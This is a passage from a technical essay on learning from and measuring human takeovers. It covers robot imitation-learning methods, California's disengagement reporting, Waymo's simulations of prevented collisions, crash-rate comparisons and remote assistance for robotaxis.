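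The corrections were often poor too. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. These figures may underrate the corrections, because the value function favours the expert policy's own way of doing the task. But in 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in.

This is why Q-OIL adds its bonus for human steps instead of relying on copying them. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. When a pretrained VLA had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of 30 trials with Q-OIL and in none with a version that lacked the bonus. In a pouring task with ten trials, the success rates were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it. Each result comes from one training run.

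### Putting the blame on the wrong step

In the mug example, the robot grasps the rim at step 50, the mug slips, and the operator takes over at step 70. The methods in the table learn different things from the same log.

| Method | The bad grasp at step 50 | What gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Nothing |
| EIL | Good enough | Steps 55 to 69 |
| RLIF | No direct penalty | Step 69 |
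| MILE | Not worth a takeover | The action the operator expected at step 70 |

EIL and MILE treat the operator's inaction at step 50 as a sign that the grasp was acceptable, although the operator hadn't noticed the problem yet. EIL's 15-step window, like Sirius's, is too short to reach back to the grasp, so EIL would count all 40 rim grasps in the hundred attempts as good enough. It would also count dropping the mug as good enough in the 10 attempts that failed without a takeover.

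RLIF can eventually find the right step, because takeovers follow rim grasps and never follow handle grasps. To do so, the critic has to carry the penalty back over 19 steps, and the lander results show that this can fail badly when the signal arrives late.

A learner can also mistake a good action for a bad one if it is wrong about what the operator expects. Suppose the robot is about to do exactly what a nervous operator would do, but the operator expects it to drop the mug. With low effort, MILE's formula gives a 16% chance of a takeover if the operator predicts the robot correctly, and 98% if they expect an action that is worse by 3. A learner that assumes the operator predicts correctly would have to conclude from such frequent takeovers that the robot's action was bad. Korkmaz and Bıyık leave the effect of mistaken expectations to future work.

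## Self-driving cars: measuring competence when a human can step in

People also use takeover logs to judge whether a machine is ready to work alone. Companies usually test self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel, whose job is to prevent the failures that would show how good the car is.

Suppose a test car starts to turn left in front of an oncoming van, and the safety driver brakes. Without the takeover, the car might have braked by itself a moment later, the van might have slowed down, or the two might have collided. Nobody can tell which, because the takeover ended the run. Kelly and colleagues could count their test car's collisions because the parked cars existed only in simulation, but a safety driver can't let a car keep driving towards a real van to see what happens. A car company therefore has to estimate the gap between assisted and autonomous success,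 which a robotics lab can measure by leaving the robot alone.

### What California's reports count

California has required companies to report disengagements since 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each yearly report gave the miles driven, the type of road, the circumstances, and who or what had initiated the disengagement. Companies did not have to say what the car would have done without the disengagement.

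The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies can leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and systems that need a driver's constant supervision (those below Level 3 on the standard automation scale). They can also leave out everything they do under a deployment permit, so the record no longer includes a company's disengagements once it moves from testing to commercial service. The department also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

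People compare them anyway, usually by dividing miles by disengagements. Let $d$ be the number of situations per mile in which the car would crash without help, $h$ the number that only look dangerous, and $q$ the share of the harmless ones in which the driver takes over. If the driver catches every real danger, then

$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{1}{d + qh}.$$

Only $d$ describes how unsafe the car would be alone, and it can't be worked out from the total. Suppose a car meets one real danger and nine harmless scares in 10,000 miles of city driving. A cautious driver takes over all ten times, and a relaxed driver takes over for the real danger and one of the scares. Both kinds of situation are a fifth as common on the freeway.

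| Miles per event | Disengagement, cautious driver | Disengagement, relaxed driver | Crash without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Freeway | 5,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

The relaxed driver in the city and the cautious driver on the freeway produce the same figure of 5,000, although the car would crash five times as often in the city. Replacing a cautious driver with a relaxed one also makes the same car seem five times better on the same streets.

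California dropped disengagement reporting in new rules approved on 28 April 2026, which California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's own text was narrower, so companies may well have disagreed about which deactivations counted.

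The replacement rules, set out in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require monthly reports of takeovers prompted by a system failure. Companies must report these takeovers even if a simulation predicts that they were unnecessary. But the rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, so a takeover may not count if the car works as designed but misjudges the speed of an oncoming van. Companies must also report hard braking, but only by the automated system, so a safety driver's emergency stop wouldn't count. The new rules may therefore miss takeovers prompted by bad driving decisions, which are the most informative about the car's driving policy.

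### Simulating what the takeover prevented

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, tried to fill in the missing outcomes. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, along with 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. (California's reports would have contained none of this, because Phoenix is in Arizona.) For every disengagement, Waymo simulated the following seconds as if nobody had taken over:

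1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the software the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data, and predicts how the car would have moved.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If not, the disengagement counts as free of contact.
3. If they overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movement. The modelled person brakes or swerves after a realistic reaction time.
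4. If the two still touch, the event counts as a simulated contact, and Waymo estimates its severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

Schwall and colleagues explain the need for the third step with a hypothetical example. Waymo's car slows down for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed, so the car behind never has to brake. In the simulation, Waymo's car does slow down, and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

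More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 contacts, which Schwall and colleagues counted beside the 18 real ones. (Two of the 29 were real collisions that, according to the simulation, would have been worse without the takeover.)

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
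| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The safety drivers changed the mix of collisions as well as the number. They could do little about a car that hit theirs from behind at a red light, but they prevented nearly all the angled collisions. Anyone looking only at the real contacts would have concluded that the car rarely had trouble with turning or crossing traffic. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe injuries, and they attributed nearly all of them at least partly to another road user's mistake.

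The number of disengagements also depends heavily on how they are defined. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch-off of the automated mode, and write that only a tiny fraction had to do with safety. If 27 disengagements led to new contacts and these were less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 230 miles.

#### How other road users would have reacted

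The simulated total depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, because in reality they were reacting to a different movement by the car. The model of human behaviour is applied only after the recorded paths overlap, so it can remove a contact from the count but can't find one that the replay missed, for example because another driver would have reacted badly to what Waymo's car did next. Waymo has since become more critical of replayed recordings. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls them insufficient because the recorded traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". The company now relies on simulations in which the other vehicles respond.

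The model also gives only one response to each situation, though real drivers' responses vary. Suppose the modelled driver approaches another car at 15 metres per second, reacts after one second and stops five metres short of it. A driver who reacts half a second later travels another 7.5 metres before braking and hits the car. If one driver in five is that slow, the expected number of contacts is 0.2, but the method records zero. In other cases it records a whole contact where most drivers would have avoided one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions and suggest using probabilities as a possible improvement.

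In one event, a vehicle came towards Waymo's car in the wrong lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the takeover. They assumed that the other driver would not react at all, reasoning that this driver was probably significantly impaired or fatigued. In the simulation, Waymo's car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. The assumption is plausible, but no one could check it because of the takeover.

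Even so, including the 29 estimated contacts is better than leaving them out. They bring the total to 2.6 times the number of real contacts, and a moderate error in the model would not account for that difference. The method is weakest for the most serious crashes, which are so rare that 6.1 million miles of driving isn't enough to estimate how often they happen.

### What changes with nobody on board

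When a car has no safety driver, researchers can observe the consequences of its mistakes instead of simulating them. In 2020, Waymo had only 65,000 driverless miles, too few to learn much from. They included one collision, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that by September 2026 the company could analyse 271 million miles, more than 4,000 times as many.

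Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,030 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles, respectively.

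The 1,030 crashes are an estimate, unlike the 185, which happened. The route matters here, as it did for disengagements, because the human drivers in the comparison must face similar roads and traffic. Schwall and colleagues also cite a federal estimate that people don't report 60% of crashes that damage only property, which is a good reason to compare injury crashes instead.

An independent analysis of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The two studies cover different periods and count different crashes, so the gap between 68% and 82% doesn't mean much. But an error in Waymo's choice of comparison is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

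Crash counts leave out failures that don't involve a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

### The help that remains

A car with nobody on board can still get human help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the workers who assist their cars remotely. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's summary of their answers, these workers step in when a car can't proceed or its software has low confidence about how to. They usually give guidance or approve a plan, and the car steers and brakes. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

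Waymo told the senator's office that its system can reject a suggestion. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a special US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help, but Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 people are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. If all the cars were on the road and each person helped one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the cars could be getting help at once. If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could answer up to 2.8 requests per car per hour. So remote staff can't be guiding every car continuously, but the figures are consistent with a car needing help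 anywhere from every half hour to once a month.

Remote help probably hides different failures from those a safety driver hides. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, and the remote assistant then needs time to understand the scene. The assistant can rarely prevent a collision at the last moment, so such rescues are unlikely to account for much of the 82%. But the assistant can help a stuck car that might otherwise stand in the road for ten minutes. Gao and colleagues' *Physical AI* separates safety from autonomy, which it defines by how much a system depends on human assistance. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence of safety, but little evidence of autonomy in this sense.

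The distinction matters for estimating how many remote staff a fleet ten times as large would need, and for predicting what would happen if the network failed. It makes little difference to passengers as long as the remote staff stay on duty.

| Published measure | Where remote help could appear |
|---|---|
| California's old disengagement reports | Only if a remote operator switched off the automated mode |
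| Crash rates | Nowhere; they cover cars that received help and cars that did not |
| California's new reports on immobilised cars | In the attempts to move the car, and in how it finally left the lane |

The new reports on immobilised cars will be the first of these measures to show remote assistance directly. Companies must report how long the car stood still and whether remote assistance tried to move it. The reports will still not record advice that keeps a car from getting stuck.

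### From measurement to training

The disengagement reports and Waymo's simulations show that human help distorts measurements of a car's competence. They leave open whether mixed control has also damaged the training of a commercial driving system, because they cover the cars' performance but not the software's training data.

Waymo's own accounts give some idea of how a developer uses such data. In the 2020 study, engineers used simulated disengagements to find and test improvements, and added each disengagement to a library of scenarios for testing later software. This treats the takeover as a marker for a difficult situation, and not as an action to copy. It avoids cloning the safety driver's mistakes, but it creates a different problem. Schwall and colleagues could have run their newest software on the 2019 disengagements. They decided that this could be misleading, because that software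 had already benefited from what engineers learned from the same events. (This is closer to the leakage of test questions than to a confusion about who was driving.)

By 2026, Waymo was also learning from miles its cars had driven autonomously. An AI system called the Critic looks for poor driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Waymo keeps the Critic separate from the driving system so that the driving system isn't "grading its own homework". A separate evaluator helps when a policy's estimates of its own performance are too high, but it would still need a record of any human help to assign credit correctly.

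Software can override the driving system too. A separate safety layer in Waymo's cars checks every planned path and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. A learner that stores the blocked plan with the safe outcome would overrate the plan, as in the experiments with safety filters, though this does little harm while the layer stays on. In its description of the layer, Waymo doesn't say whether its training data keep the blocked plan or the path the car took instead.

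The crosswalk example shows what could go wrong if a company did clone its safety drivers. The driver maintains speed because the pedestrian's posture or gaze suggests they will stay on the pavement. If the cameras don't capture that cue clearly, the policy could learn not to slow down for pedestrians near crosswalks. HG-DAgger's filter would keep this takeover, although the policy's cautious action might have been better to learn.

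Remote advice is harder to label. Suppose a car stops at a blocked junction, a remote worker tells it that the left lane is open, and the car drives through. The car was in control the whole time, so a log with only the labels "human" and "policy" would show "policy" at every step. If the log omits the advice, the car appears to have identified the open lane on its own, and a model trained on this record has the same problem as the model that copied the expert with the two boxes.

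If a log leaves out a remote worker's advice, the worker's mistake can also look like the car's. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker had given it incorrect information, according to Markey's office. To learn correctly from that event, a system would need a record of the car's query, the worker's answer, and the car's decision to follow it.
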